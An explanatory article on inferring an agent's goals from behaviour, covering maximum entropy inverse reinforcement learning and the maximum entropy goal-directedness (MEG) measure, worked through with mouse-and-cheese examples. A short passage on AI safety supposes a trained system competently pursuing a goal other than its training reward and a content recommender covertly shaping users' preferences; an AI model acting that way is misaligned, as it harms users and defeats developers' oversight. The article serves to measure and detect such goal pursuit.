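# Known-utility and unknown-utility inference of an agent's goals from its behaviour in reinforcement learning

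## Two questions about an agent's behaviour and the terms needed to ask them

Goal inference means working out from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Much of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. An observer can infer goals in two ways. In known-utility inference, the observer names one goal in advance and measures how well pursuing it accounts for the behaviour. In unknown-utility inference, the observer searches a set of candidate goals for the one that, pursued with some level of skill, best accounts for the behaviour.

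*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse at the centre of a grid. A block of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell which, and it moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To what extent is this mouse directed at cheese? And what, if anything, is it directed at?

The two questions can have different answers. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese on half of its trials, as often as a mouse that picks a side at random, so an observer who considers only cheese as a goal cannot tell the two apart. Yet the left-going mouse is perfectly predictable, and an observer who included "be on the left" among the possible goals would identify that goal at once. No goal predicts the random mouse's behaviour better than chance does.

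### The mouse as a decision process

Researchers usually describe a situation like this as a Markov decision process. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each starting state, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, a horizon (the number of steps) and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. The mouse's process has two starting states (cheese left, cheese right), two actions and one step, with a reward of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

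A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each state. π(a | s) is the probability that policy π picks action a in state s, and the mouse's policy gives probability 0.8 to whichever move leads to the cheese. Reward is the number the agent receives at each step, and utility is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode. If the episode has only one step, the two are equal. If the mouse had to cross several squares and lost a little for each, each gain or loss would be a reward and their total would be the utility. Expected utility is the average utility over all the randomness in the policy and the environment. For the 80% mouse it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Choosing by coin toss has an expected utility of 0, and always going to the cheese is the optimal policy because its expected utility is 1, the highest possible.

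Expected utility measures how well the mouse does, and entropy measures how unpredictable it is. In a single state, the entropy of a policy is −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), summed over the actions. The entropy of a whole policy is this quantity averaged over the states the agent meets and summed over the steps. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The coin-tossing mouse has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the 80% mouse has 0.50, and a mouse that never varies has 0. This quantity is called causal entropy because each term depends only on what the agent could know when it acted. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy of entire trajectories would also include the randomness of the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

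We also need a score for forecasts. Before each trial, an observer states a probability for each move, and the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the move the mouse made. A perfect forecast scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. Against the 80% mouse, a forecast of "80% towards the cheese" averages −0.50, and an uninformed forecast of "50%" averages −0.69. A forecast of "99%" averages −0.93, worse than the uninformed one, because it gives wrong turns a probability of only 1%. A forecast of certainty scores minus infinity at the first wrong turn. Any account of goal pursuit that leaves no room for mistakes would therefore rule out cheese as this mouse's goal, however often the mouse ate it.

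### Turning a goal into a forecast

Knowing that a mouse wants cheese is not enough to predict its behaviour, because many policies reach the same expected utility. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time on either side has an expected utility of 0.6, and so does one that always finds it on the left but only 60% of the time on the right. The second mouse's policy has lower entropy (0.34 nats, compared with 0.50), so an observer who predicted it would be assuming a difference between left and right that the goal does not justify.

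Under the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, we choose the most random policy that meets the constraint. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describe this as choosing the "least committed" distribution. They also proved that this distribution, used to forecast the agent's behaviour, has the best worst-case log-probability score when the true behaviour could be any behaviour that meets the constraint.

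For a single decision the mathematics is short. Maximise the entropy plus β times the expected utility, where β is a number that sets the exchange rate between them. At the maximum, ln π(a | s) must equal β times the expected utility of action a, plus a constant that is the same for every action. Exponentiating, and scaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the Boltzmann formula:

π(a | s) = exp(β × E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | a′, s])

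Here E[U | a, s] is the expected utility of action a in state s, and β is the rationality parameter. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions a′. For the mouse, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)) of moving towards the cheese.

| β | Probability of moving towards the cheese | Expected utility | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
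| 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| infinity | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At β = 0, utility has no influence and the agent chooses uniformly at random. At moderate positive values, the agent is more likely to take the better action but not certain to. The mouse that takes the better action 80% of the time has β = ln 2, or about 0.69. As β goes to infinity, the policy becomes optimal. A negative β describes an agent that avoids the utility, which in this example is a mouse that avoids cheese.

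Despite its name, the "rationality parameter" β may not measure how rational the agent is. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that two accounts of the agent lead to the same formula. In one, the agent gets a bonus for randomising. In the other, which comes from economics, the agent always takes the option it likes best, but its preferences include a private shock that the observer never sees. Under the second account, the mouse's wrong turns might not be mistakes, since it may, for example, have smelled a cat. No record of states and actions could show which account is right, but forecasts are the same under either. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the economists' account because they see no clear reason why an agent should care about the entropy of its own policy.

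### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a policy or a record of behaviour and looks for the reward function. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem for machine learning in 1998, though control engineers had worked on a similar one since the 1960s. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) developed methods for solving it in Markov decision processes. They intended these for teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and for discovering what reward a natural system is optimising.

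The engineering use became popular largely because rewards are hard to write down. For example, nobody has a ready formula for a well-cleaned table. A reward function learned from demonstrations can also guide behaviour in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, whereas a copied policy may not. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

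Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and found that even then a large set of reward functions fits any one policy. The 80% mouse sometimes goes one way and sometimes the other, which can be optimal only if both ways are equally good. Assuming that this mouse is optimal therefore implies that its utility function is indifferent to cheese, which is surely the wrong conclusion.

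Maximum entropy methods dropped the assumption that the agent always acts optimally. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the route choices of taxi drivers, whose behaviour is noisy and imperfect. The probability of a route rises exponentially with its reward, so a poor route is unlikely but still possible. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, treated the road network as a decision process with more than 300,000 states, and learned how drivers weigh features such as road type, speed and turns. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route matched the driver's actual route for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route.

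The same work showed a problem with applying the Boltzmann formula one junction at a time. For example, a driver may have three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch and split later. If the driver at each junction compares only the best route available in each direction, the lone route gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. Ziebart's model gives each route a third. Step-by-step choices can produce this result only if the value of an action reflects all the continuations it opens up. The soft Q-value does this, and it replaces expected utility in the formula when a task has more than one step. On the held-out taxi trips, the route-based model averaged a log-probability of −6.85, against −7.91 for the junction-by-junction model.

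The 2008 method handled randomness in the environment only approximately. The 2010 paper instead used causal entropy, which suits environments where an action's outcome is uncertain. Ziebart and colleagues tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five flawed demonstrations they made by adding noise to a controller built for hovering. An older method, which looked for a cost function that made the flawed flights optimal, produced a poor controller because no such function existed. The maximum causal entropy model recovered a cost function whose optimal controller flew at least as well as the demonstrations. However, as Gleave and Toyer put it, the model treats suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so it does not account for systematic ones, such as those of a mouse that reliably overlooks cheese on one side.

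### Prediction as the test for a goal

IRL infers which goal an agent is pursuing and assumes that there is one. An IRL algorithm will return a reward function even for the coin-tossing mouse, though it may be a flat one. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that inferring a system's intentions in this way does not establish whether it is an agent. A measure of goal-directedness addresses that gap by quantifying the extent to which there is a goal. MacDermott and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is based on how much better a goal predicts behaviour than uniform random choice does.

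The case for using prediction as the test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considered how to play against a chess computer too complicated for anyone to predict from its circuits or its program. The player's best hope is to assume that the computer has certain information and goals, work out the most rational move, and expect that one. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and noted that people often take it towards animals. Anyone shown a mouse with a cat at one hole and cheese at another can say which way it will go. Someone taking the stance starts by assuming full rationality and lowers the estimate when performance reveals flaws, much as an observer of the 80% mouse would lower β from infinity. Dennett left open in 1971 whether such systems really have beliefs and desires, but Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, held that any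 system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. This claim is contentious, and he admitted that it had persuaded few people. The measurement requires only the weaker position that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it improves predictions of the system's behaviour. The test must also compare these predictions with those of other explanations, because the strategy works to some extent even on thermostats and lightning. If we said that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we would, as Orseau and colleagues observe, have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newtonian physics predicts the path more easily.

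These questions matter in practice to AI safety researchers because many of the feared harms from advanced AI depend on systems that pursue goals. Some prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, have called for building systems that are explicitly not agents. Developers know what reward they trained a system on, but training does not guarantee that the system pursues it. Suppose that a trainer had rewarded all three mice for finding cheese. The 80% mouse learned to seek it, if imperfectly. The left-going mouse learned something else, perhaps because the cheese was usually on the left during training, and the coin-tossing mouse learned nothing. Known-utility inference, with the training reward as the named goal, identifies the cheese-seeker but scores both of the others zero. Telling those two apart requires a search over other goals, and it matters because a system that competently pursues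 the wrong goal is more dangerous than one that acts aimlessly. Sometimes the observer has no specific goal to name. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of an observer who suspects that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but has no clear idea in which direction.

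## Scoring a policy against a utility function fixed in advance

MacDermott and colleagues compute known-utility MEG from forecasts of the agent's behaviour. The observer chooses a utility function, U, and makes one forecast for each level of success the agent might have under U. MEG is the score of the forecast that best fits the agent's behaviour, minus the score of uniform guessing.

The forecasts come from the principle of maximum entropy. Write E_π[U] for the expected utility of policy π, and H(π) for its causal entropy. An expected utility u is attainable if at least one policy reaches it. For the mouse, every u from −1 to 1 is attainable. For each attainable u, the observer takes the policy that is as random as possible while still reaching u:

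π_u = the policy with the highest H(π) among those with E_π[U] = u

For u = 0.6, this is the policy of going to the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on. (MacDermott and colleagues, who use the same example, label this policy by its success rate of 0.8, not by its expected utility.) The policies π_u for all attainable values of u make up the maximum entropy policy set of U. The goal-directedness of an observed policy π with respect to U is then

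MEG_U(π) = max over u of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_u(a | s) − ln(1/k) ) ]

Here k is the number of actions, the sum runs over the steps of an episode, and the average is over the states and actions that occur when the agent follows π.

For the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, the best forecast is 80%, which scores −0.50 on average. A forecast of 70% averages −0.53, and a forecast of 90% averages −0.54. Uniform guessing averages −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. The best forecast gives the mouse's actual move a probability of 0.61 on a typical trial (the geometric mean), compared with 0.50 for uniform guessing. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the best forecast is 100%, which scores 0, so the MEG is 0.69 nats.

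### Forecasts for tasks with several steps

For a single decision, the Boltzmann formula gives every policy in the set directly. Longer tasks need the soft Q-value, which is the reward an action brings now plus the soft value of the state it leads to. The calculation runs backwards from the last step, n. With r_t for the reward at step t and s′ for the next state:

Q_n(s, a) = E[r_n | s, a]

V_t(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q_t(s, a)), summed over the actions

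Q_t(s, a) = E[r_t + V_{t+1}(s′) | s, a], for t earlier than n

The soft-optimal policy π_β picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q_t(s, a)). At β = 0, where the formula for V would divide by zero, π_β is the uniform policy. Gleave and Toyer point out that these equations match value iteration, a standard way of finding optimal policies, except that value iteration gives each state the value of its best action. The soft value V depends on the values of the other actions too, and approaches the value of the best one as β goes to infinity.

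In one maze, the mouse turns left or right twice. If it goes left first, it finds cheese whichever way it turns next. If it goes right first, only one of the two turns leads to cheese. The utility is again +1 or −1. With β = ln 2, the soft value is 2 on the left and 1.32 on the right, and the soft-optimal policy goes left 62% of the time. Each of the three paths to cheese has a probability of 31%, and the path that misses it has a probability of 8%. Gleave and Toyer prove that when each move has only one possible outcome and the starting state is fixed, the probability of a whole path is proportional to exp(β × its utility), so the three paths to cheese are equally likely.

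MacDermott and colleagues use Ziebart's earlier result about maximum causal entropy to prove that in a Markov decision process each attainable u has exactly one maximum entropy policy, and that this policy is soft-optimal for some β between minus infinity and infinity. This makes the computation much easier, because it only requires searching for β instead of searching through policies.

### Fitting the rationality parameter

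A soft-optimal policy gives an action the log-probability β(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)). The observer adds up one such term for each step. Each Q-value includes the average soft value of the next state, and the following term subtracts that soft value again. On average, everything cancels except the rewards and the soft value of the starting state:

average log-probability = β E_π[U] − C(β)

C(β) is the average, over the starting states, of ln Σ exp(β Q_1(s, a)). It depends on the task and on β but not on the agent's policy, since the environment picks the starting state. Gleave and Toyer derive the same expression for a reward function that an algorithm is learning, and here β × U replaces that reward. In the one-step mouse example, C(β) = ln(exp(β) + exp(−β)). At β = ln 2, the average log-probability is 0.69 × 0.6 − ln 2.5 = −0.50, matching the direct calculation.

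C(β) is also the highest value that any policy can give to the sum "entropy plus β × expected utility", and the soft-optimal policy is the one that reaches it. If β rises slightly, C(β) therefore rises at a rate equal to that policy's expected utility, which we can write E_β[U]. The slope of the average log-probability is the difference between two expected utilities:

slope = E_π[U] − E_β[U]

The observer should raise β if the agent does better than the forecast and lower it if the agent does worse. The algorithm from MacDermott and colleagues repeats this adjustment. It starts from some β, runs soft value iteration to get π_β, computes the slope of the average log-probability with respect to β, adds a small multiple of that slope to β, and repeats until β settles. It then returns the average log-probability minus the score of uniform guessing. The average log-probability is a concave function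 of β, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak.

For the 80% mouse, with a starting value of 0 and a multiplier of 1, the successive values of β are 0.600, 0.663, 0.683 and 0.689, approaching ln 2 ≈ 0.693. For the mouse that always reaches the cheese, the slope is positive at every finite β, so β grows forever, but the score approaches 0.693 and is already 0.675 at β = 2.

For this calculation, the observer needs the agent's expected utility, which can be estimated by watching the agent, and access to the environment, because finding E_β[U] means running policies that the agent never used. MacDermott and colleagues list the need for access as a limitation, since an observer can't compute MEG from a record of behaviour alone.

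Short records can also distort the score. The cancellation above assumes that next states follow their true probabilities, and Gleave and Toyer note that this holds only approximately in a finite sample. Chance results also push the score up, because it can never be negative. For example, a coin-tossing mouse has a true MEG of 0, but in about a third of all ten-trial records it will go to the cheese at least seven times or at most three. An observer who scored the mouse from such a record alone would give it 0.08 or more.

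### A measure of performance

The average log-probability depends on the agent's policy only through the expected utility E_π[U]. Two policies with the same expected utility in the same task therefore have the same MEG, even if they otherwise differ. The table compares seven mice in the one-step task.

| Mouse | Expected utility | Best β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | infinity | 0.69 |
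| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Always finds it on the left, 60% of the time on the right | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes away from the cheese 80% of the time | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | −1 | minus infinity | 0.69 |

At the best β the slope is zero, so the forecast has the same expected utility as the agent. This leads to a second way of reading the score. If we apply the formula to the soft-optimal policy itself, its average log-probability is minus its entropy, and so

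MEG_U(π) = n ln k − H(π_β)

The term n ln k is the entropy of uniform random choice over n steps, and H(π_β) is the most entropy a policy can have while doing as well as the agent does. MEG is therefore the least randomness an agent must give up to reach that expected utility. For the 80% mouse this is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. The mouse that is better on the left has an entropy about 0.36 nats below that of a coin toss, though it needs to give up only 0.19 to do as well. The left-going mouse gives up all its randomness without raising its expected utility.

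Known-utility MEG thus measures performance and cannot separate skill from intent. Suppose one mouse wants only cheese but has a blocked nose, so it guesses the correct side 80% of the time. Another has a perfect sense of smell but is only mildly hungry, so it turns away from the cheese 20% of the time. Both score 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a good measure would distinguish an agent's orientation towards a goal from its capacity to reach it. Everitt and colleagues attempt this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) by comparing an agent's performance with what its capabilities would allow.

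MEG improves on raw expected utility by accounting for the difficulty of the goal. Suppose the mouse faces four holes instead of two, with cheese behind one. A mouse that always picks the right hole scores ln 4, or 1.39, and one that picks it 80% of the time scores 0.67. The second score is almost as high as that for perfect performance with two holes, because an 80% success rate is much harder to reach by chance when there are four. Success at an easy task scores low. In the two-turn maze, where three of the four paths lead to cheese, a mouse that always reaches the cheese scores only ln 4 − ln 3, or 0.29. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as the right result, because an agent's success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation when more policies do well at the goal.

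In any one task, the score is zero when the agent's expected utility equals that of uniform random choice, and it rises as expected utility moves away from that level in either direction. The rise gets steeper with distance. For the one-step mouse, raising the success rate from 50% to 80% adds 0.19 to the score, and raising it from 80% to 100% adds 0.50.

### Changing the units of utility

Maximum causal entropy IRL assigns a probability to behaviour under any reward function, so one can score a policy by entering U as the reward and comparing the resulting log-probability with that of uniform guessing. However, this fixes β at 1, which makes the score depend on the units of U.

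With utilities of +1 and −1, the model gives each move of the mouse that always reaches the cheese a probability of 0.88, for an average log-probability of −0.13. Doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 raises the probability to 0.98 and the average to −0.018, even though the doubled utilities represent the same preferences over all options and gambles. For the 80% mouse, doubling the utilities lowers the average from −0.53 to −0.82, below the −0.69 of uniform guessing. The observer's choice of units can therefore determine whether the same mouse appears to pursue cheese.

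Fitting β removes the problem. When the utilities double, the best β for the 80% mouse halves, from 0.69 to 0.35. The product β × U stays the same, so the forecast and the score don't change.

IRL algorithms avoid this difficulty because they learn the reward function, including its scale. In the version that Gleave and Toyer present first, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing a state and action, such as the type of road a driver takes. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the average features of its own policy match those of the demonstrator. As the weights grow, the policy changes from nearly random to nearly deterministic, so they have the same effect as β. Known-utility MEG is the same procedure with a single feature, U, and a single weight, β. Matching the average feature then means matching the agent's expected utility, which is the condition for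 a zero slope.

Gleave and Toyer warn that the maximum entropy justification does not apply in the same way when the reward is not linear in its parameters, although the method still seems to work well. This does not affect known-utility MEG, because the observer fits only β, and β × U is linear in β even if U is a very complicated function of the states the agent passes through.

MacDermott and colleagues prove the general result without using β. Let a second utility function be a × U + b, with a not equal to zero. A policy has an expected utility of u under U exactly when it has an expected utility of a × u + b under the second function. Both functions therefore group policies by expected utility in the same way. The most random policy in each group is the same, so both functions have the same maximum entropy policy set, and every policy scores the same against both.

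### The range of the score

MEG always lies between 0 and n ln k. It cannot be negative because the observer can always choose the uniform policy as the forecast and get a score of 0. The uniform policy belongs to the maximum entropy policy set because no policy has more entropy, so it is the most random way of reaching its own expected utility. MEG cannot exceed n ln k because no log-probability is greater than 0 and the uniform forecast averages −n ln k.

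An agent reaches the upper limit if its policy is the only optimal one. Such a policy is deterministic, and the corresponding forecast predicts every action with certainty. If several policies are optimal, the most random optimal forecast spreads its probability over more than one action, which lowers the score. This is why an optimal policy in the two-turn maze scores only 0.29, when the limit is 1.39. If every policy is optimal, they all score 0.

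The upper limit grows with the number of steps, so a long task can produce a higher score than a short one even if the agent is no more reliable at each step. Dividing by the number of steps could make tasks of different lengths comparable. If a task never ends, the total may grow without limit, so the score has to be defined per step. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) gives a suitable definition of causal entropy, the average per step as the number of steps goes to infinity.

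The score also depends on how the observer divides behaviour into actions. If the observer of the one-step mouse counts "go right, starting with the left foot" and "go right, starting with the right foot" as separate actions, uniform guessing gives each of the three actions a probability of one third. A mouse that always reaches the cheese then scores ln 3, or 1.10, when the cheese is on the left, and ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41, when it is on the right. The average is 0.75, up from 0.69, although the mouse has not changed. It is therefore safest to compare agents that share a task and a list of actions.

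### Agents that avoid the goal

A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19, the same as the mouse that goes towards it 80% of the time. The invariance result allows a to be negative, so multiplying U by −1 doesn't change the score, even though it turns a reward for getting cheese into a reward for missing it.

This result makes sense because MEG measures prediction. A mouse that reliably avoids cheese must be responding to where the cheese is, and an observer who knows this can predict its moves as well as those of a mouse that seeks cheese. The unsigned score also suits an observer who does not know whether the agent is pursuing or avoiding an outcome, as with the content recommender.

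However, seeking and avoiding are not always equally difficult. In the two-turn maze, only one path misses the cheese, so a mouse that always takes it scores the full 1.39, nearly five times as much as a mouse that always finds cheese. A mouse that finds cheese on half of its trips scores 0.14, and its best β is −0.55. This β is negative because a mouse turning at random would find cheese more often, on three trips out of four.

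For many purposes, it matters whether an agent pursues a goal or avoids it. A developer who trained a system to help its users would not want a system that reliably harms them to get the same score as one that reliably helps them. The simplest signed variant gives MEG the sign of the fitted β, so the mouse in the last example scores −0.14. This takes no extra computation, because β is positive when the agent's expected utility is above that of uniform random choice and negative when it is below. An observer who cares only about pursuit could instead restrict β to zero and above, so that every agent that does worse than chance scores 0. With either change, multiplying the utility function by a negative number can change the score, but multiplying it by a positive number still cannot, so the choice of units has no effect. The capability-based measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of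 Large Language Models* is also signed, with negative values for performance worse than random.

### Goals the agent cannot affect

If nothing an agent does can influence U, its MEG with respect to U is zero. For example, a mouse has zero MEG with respect to a utility function that depends only on tomorrow's weather, however regularly the mouse moves. MacDermott and colleagues state the condition using a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. MEG is zero if no path of arrows leads from the agent's decisions to any variable on which U depends. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so there is only one attainable u. The most random policy that attains it is the uniform one, so the only available forecast is no better than uniform guessing.

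Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition with cases of this kind. In one, the mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so even random wandering is optimal. They conclude that the definition, unless qualified, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so random and optimal behaviour are again the same. They accept that the result about causal influence may resolve the stone case.

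Under MEG, an agent counts as goal-directed only if the goal predicts its behaviour better than uniform guessing does. Their objection would succeed against a definition that required only optimal behaviour. In the empty grid, the utility is −1 whatever the mouse does, so the only forecast is the uniform one and the score is 0. The stone also scores 0, whether the observer models it as having a single action (ln 1 is 0) or several actions that have no effect.

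In the harder case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard say the result about causal influence might cover this, depending on how we formalise the example and what it means to affect a utility function. They have a point about the wording, because the mouse's choices lead to different states along the way. An observer might well draw arrows from the decision to those states and from the states to the utility, and then the condition about paths does not hold.

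The score is still zero. The proof uses the missing path only to show that all policies have the same expected utility, and in the black hole example they do, however the observer draws the diagram. The score does depend on which utility function the observer specifies. Suppose the hole is further away on one side and the mouse always goes that way. Its MEG is 0 with respect to ending up in the hole, but 0.69 with respect to staying out of the hole for as long as possible. The second score is reasonable because the mouse can affect how long it survives.

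In a footnote, Rajcic and Søgaard add that when the mouse has no influence, 0 is the highest possible score as well as the lowest, which they take to mean that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, not that none are. But MEG is an absolute quantity, the number of nats by which assuming a goal improves a forecast, and here the improvement is zero. The objection would be serious if MEG were a percentage of the highest score available in the task, since the result would then be 0 divided by 0. Still, a score of 0 does not show that the mouse does not want cheese. A starving mouse and a well-fed one would both score 0 in an empty grid, and MacDermott and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a lack of it.

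## Fitting the utility function and the rationality level together

A mouse that scores 0 against cheese may still be pursuing something else. To find out, the observer needs a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues define unknown-utility MEG as the highest known-utility score that any member of the class achieves:

MEG_Θ(π) = max over θ in Θ of MEG_{U_θ}(π)

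Here θ is a number or list of numbers that specifies one utility function, U_θ, and Θ is the set of permitted values of θ. All the candidate utility functions share the same states, actions and environment. Known-utility MEG already takes a maximum over attainable levels of expected utility, so when the utility function is unknown, the observer makes one forecast for each pair of a utility function and an attainable expected utility, and keeps the forecast that fits best.

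Suppose the class contains every weighted sum of two goals, getting the cheese and being on the left:

U = c × (+1 for cheese, −1 for none) + l × (+1 for left, −1 for right)

The weights c and l make up θ. The table gives the scores of four mice in the one-step task, in nats.

| Mouse | Cheese alone | Left alone | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time on either side | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
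| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 90% of the time on the left, 70% on the right | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The last mouse finds the cheese on 80% of its trials overall, so it gets the same score as the first mouse when cheese is the only candidate utility function. The best-fitting weighted sum gives cheese about 2.3 times the weight of being on the left, and correctly predicts the mouse's success rate on both sides. Adding candidates to the class can raise the score but never lower it, so a score means little unless the observer reports what the class contained.

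### Searching by gradient

An observer can't test every member of an infinite class one at a time. If U_θ varies smoothly with θ, though, the method for fitting β extends to θ. The slope of the average log-probability with respect to β has the same form as for a known utility function, and there is now a second slope:

slope in θ = β × (E_π[∇U_θ] − E_{θ,β}[∇U_θ])

E_{θ,β} is the average under the soft-optimal policy for U_θ at rationality β, and ∇U_θ lists how fast the utility changes with each number in θ. For the weighted sum, ∇U_θ is the pair of features, cheese and left. If β is positive and the mouse gets more cheese than forecast, the observer should raise the weight on cheese.

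The algorithm from MacDermott and colleagues alternates soft value iteration with small adjustments, as it does for a known utility function, but each round adjusts θ as well as β. The step for θ leaves out the factor β. This changes only the size of the step when β is positive, but when β is negative the step moves θ in a direction that reduces the objective, so an implementation should restore the factor or keep β above zero.

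For the mouse that succeeds 90% of the time on the left and 70% on the right, the algorithm starts with β = 1, both weights at zero and a multiplier of 1, and uses the published step. The first forecast is uniform and averages 0 on both features, while the mouse averages 0.6 on cheese and 0.2 on left, so the weights become c = 0.6 and l = 0.2. The next step raises them to 0.68 and 0.26, and β to 1.06. The three values settle near c = 0.70, l = 0.31 and β = 1.09, and the algorithm returns 0.23.

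The result is only guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true maximum, because any θ and β the algorithm stops at define one of the forecasts in the set, and their score can't exceed that of the best forecast. If the utility function is a weighted sum of features, the average log-probability is a concave function of the products β × c and β × l, so it has no lower peaks where the algorithm could get stuck. A neural network can represent very complicated utility functions, but the average log-probability may then have many lower peaks.

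A search can miss the best-fitting utility function even when there is only one parameter to fit. Suppose a mouse chooses among ten holes in a row. It picks hole 2 on 60% of trials and hole 9 on 30%, and divides the rest evenly among the other eight. Each candidate utility function rewards being at position θ and falls off steeply on either side. The score is 0.75 at θ = 2 and 0.15 at θ = 9, and it drops if θ moves slightly away from either value. A search that starts near hole 9 will stop there and return 0.15, a fifth of the score at θ = 2.

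The usual precaution is to run the search from many starting points. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026), which sorts unlabelled trajectories by the reward each agent pursues and by its temperature (1/β), starts from many combinations of rewards and temperatures and keeps the run with the highest log-probability. For MEG, every run gives a lower bound, so the highest is the most informative. In large environments, exact soft value iteration is too slow, so the observer has to estimate the forecasts by sampling or a similar method, and the bound becomes approximate too.

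### Strong preferences or precise choices

If the search for the same mouse starts from β = 2 instead of 1, it settles near c = 0.41, l = 0.18 and β = 1.87. The score is again 0.23. The weights are smaller and β is larger than before, but the products β × c and β × l are still 0.76 and 0.34.

This happens in every Markov decision process. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the soft-optimal policy for the utility function a × U at rationality β is identical to the one for U at rationality a × β. The proof works backwards from the last step. There, multiplying the rewards by a multiplies every Q-value by a. At earlier steps, the soft value of the next state for a × U is

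(1/β) ln Σ exp(β × a × Q) = a × (1/(aβ)) ln Σ exp(aβ × Q)

The right-hand side is a times the soft value for U at rationality aβ, so all the Q-values scale by a at every step. Since the policy depends only on β times the Q-values, it is the same whether a multiplies the utility or β.

If the class contains every rescaling of its members, β is therefore redundant. The observer could fix it at 1, search over θ alone and get the same score. The fitted β alone also doesn't measure how precisely the agent chooses. For example, suppose one mouse values cheese at +1 and missing it at −1, with β = 0.69, and another values them at +10 and −10, with β = 0.069. The second mouse cares ten times as much but chooses ten times less precisely. Both go to the cheese 80% of the time, and they would also behave alike in any other task made up of the same outcomes. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli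 and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in two-player games, where a highly rational player with little at stake is indistinguishable from an erratic one with a lot at stake.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) points out that when a model fixes β, assuming a larger reward means assuming a more capable expert, so a user who changes the reward must also readjust β.

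### What a normalisation settles

The standard solution is to fix the size of the utility function by convention. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the 80% mouse must have β = 0.69. Zhu and colleagues use a more general convention, shifting the rewards in each state so that their weighted average over the actions is zero and then scaling the whole reward function to length 1. They prove that, under this convention, the probabilities of sufficiently long trajectories determine both the reward and the temperature if the environment is known and every state is reachable from every other. Their theorem covers rewards that are weighted sums of suitable known features.

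Assuming the wrong reward size does limited damage. In simulated games, Virk and colleagues gave their method assumed reward sizes ranging from a tenth of the true size to ten times it. The estimated temperature was off by about the same factor, but the direction of the reward, meaning the relative weights of its features, stayed accurate. They also compared their method with one that assumes a temperature. When the true temperature was 2, assuming 1 gave an error of 0.50 in the reward and assuming 4 gave an error of 1.04, against 0.12 for their method. But the true reward vector had length 1, so halving it would produce an error of 0.5 and doubling it an error of 1. Nearly all of the extra error was therefore in the scale, which their method got right because they gave it the true length.

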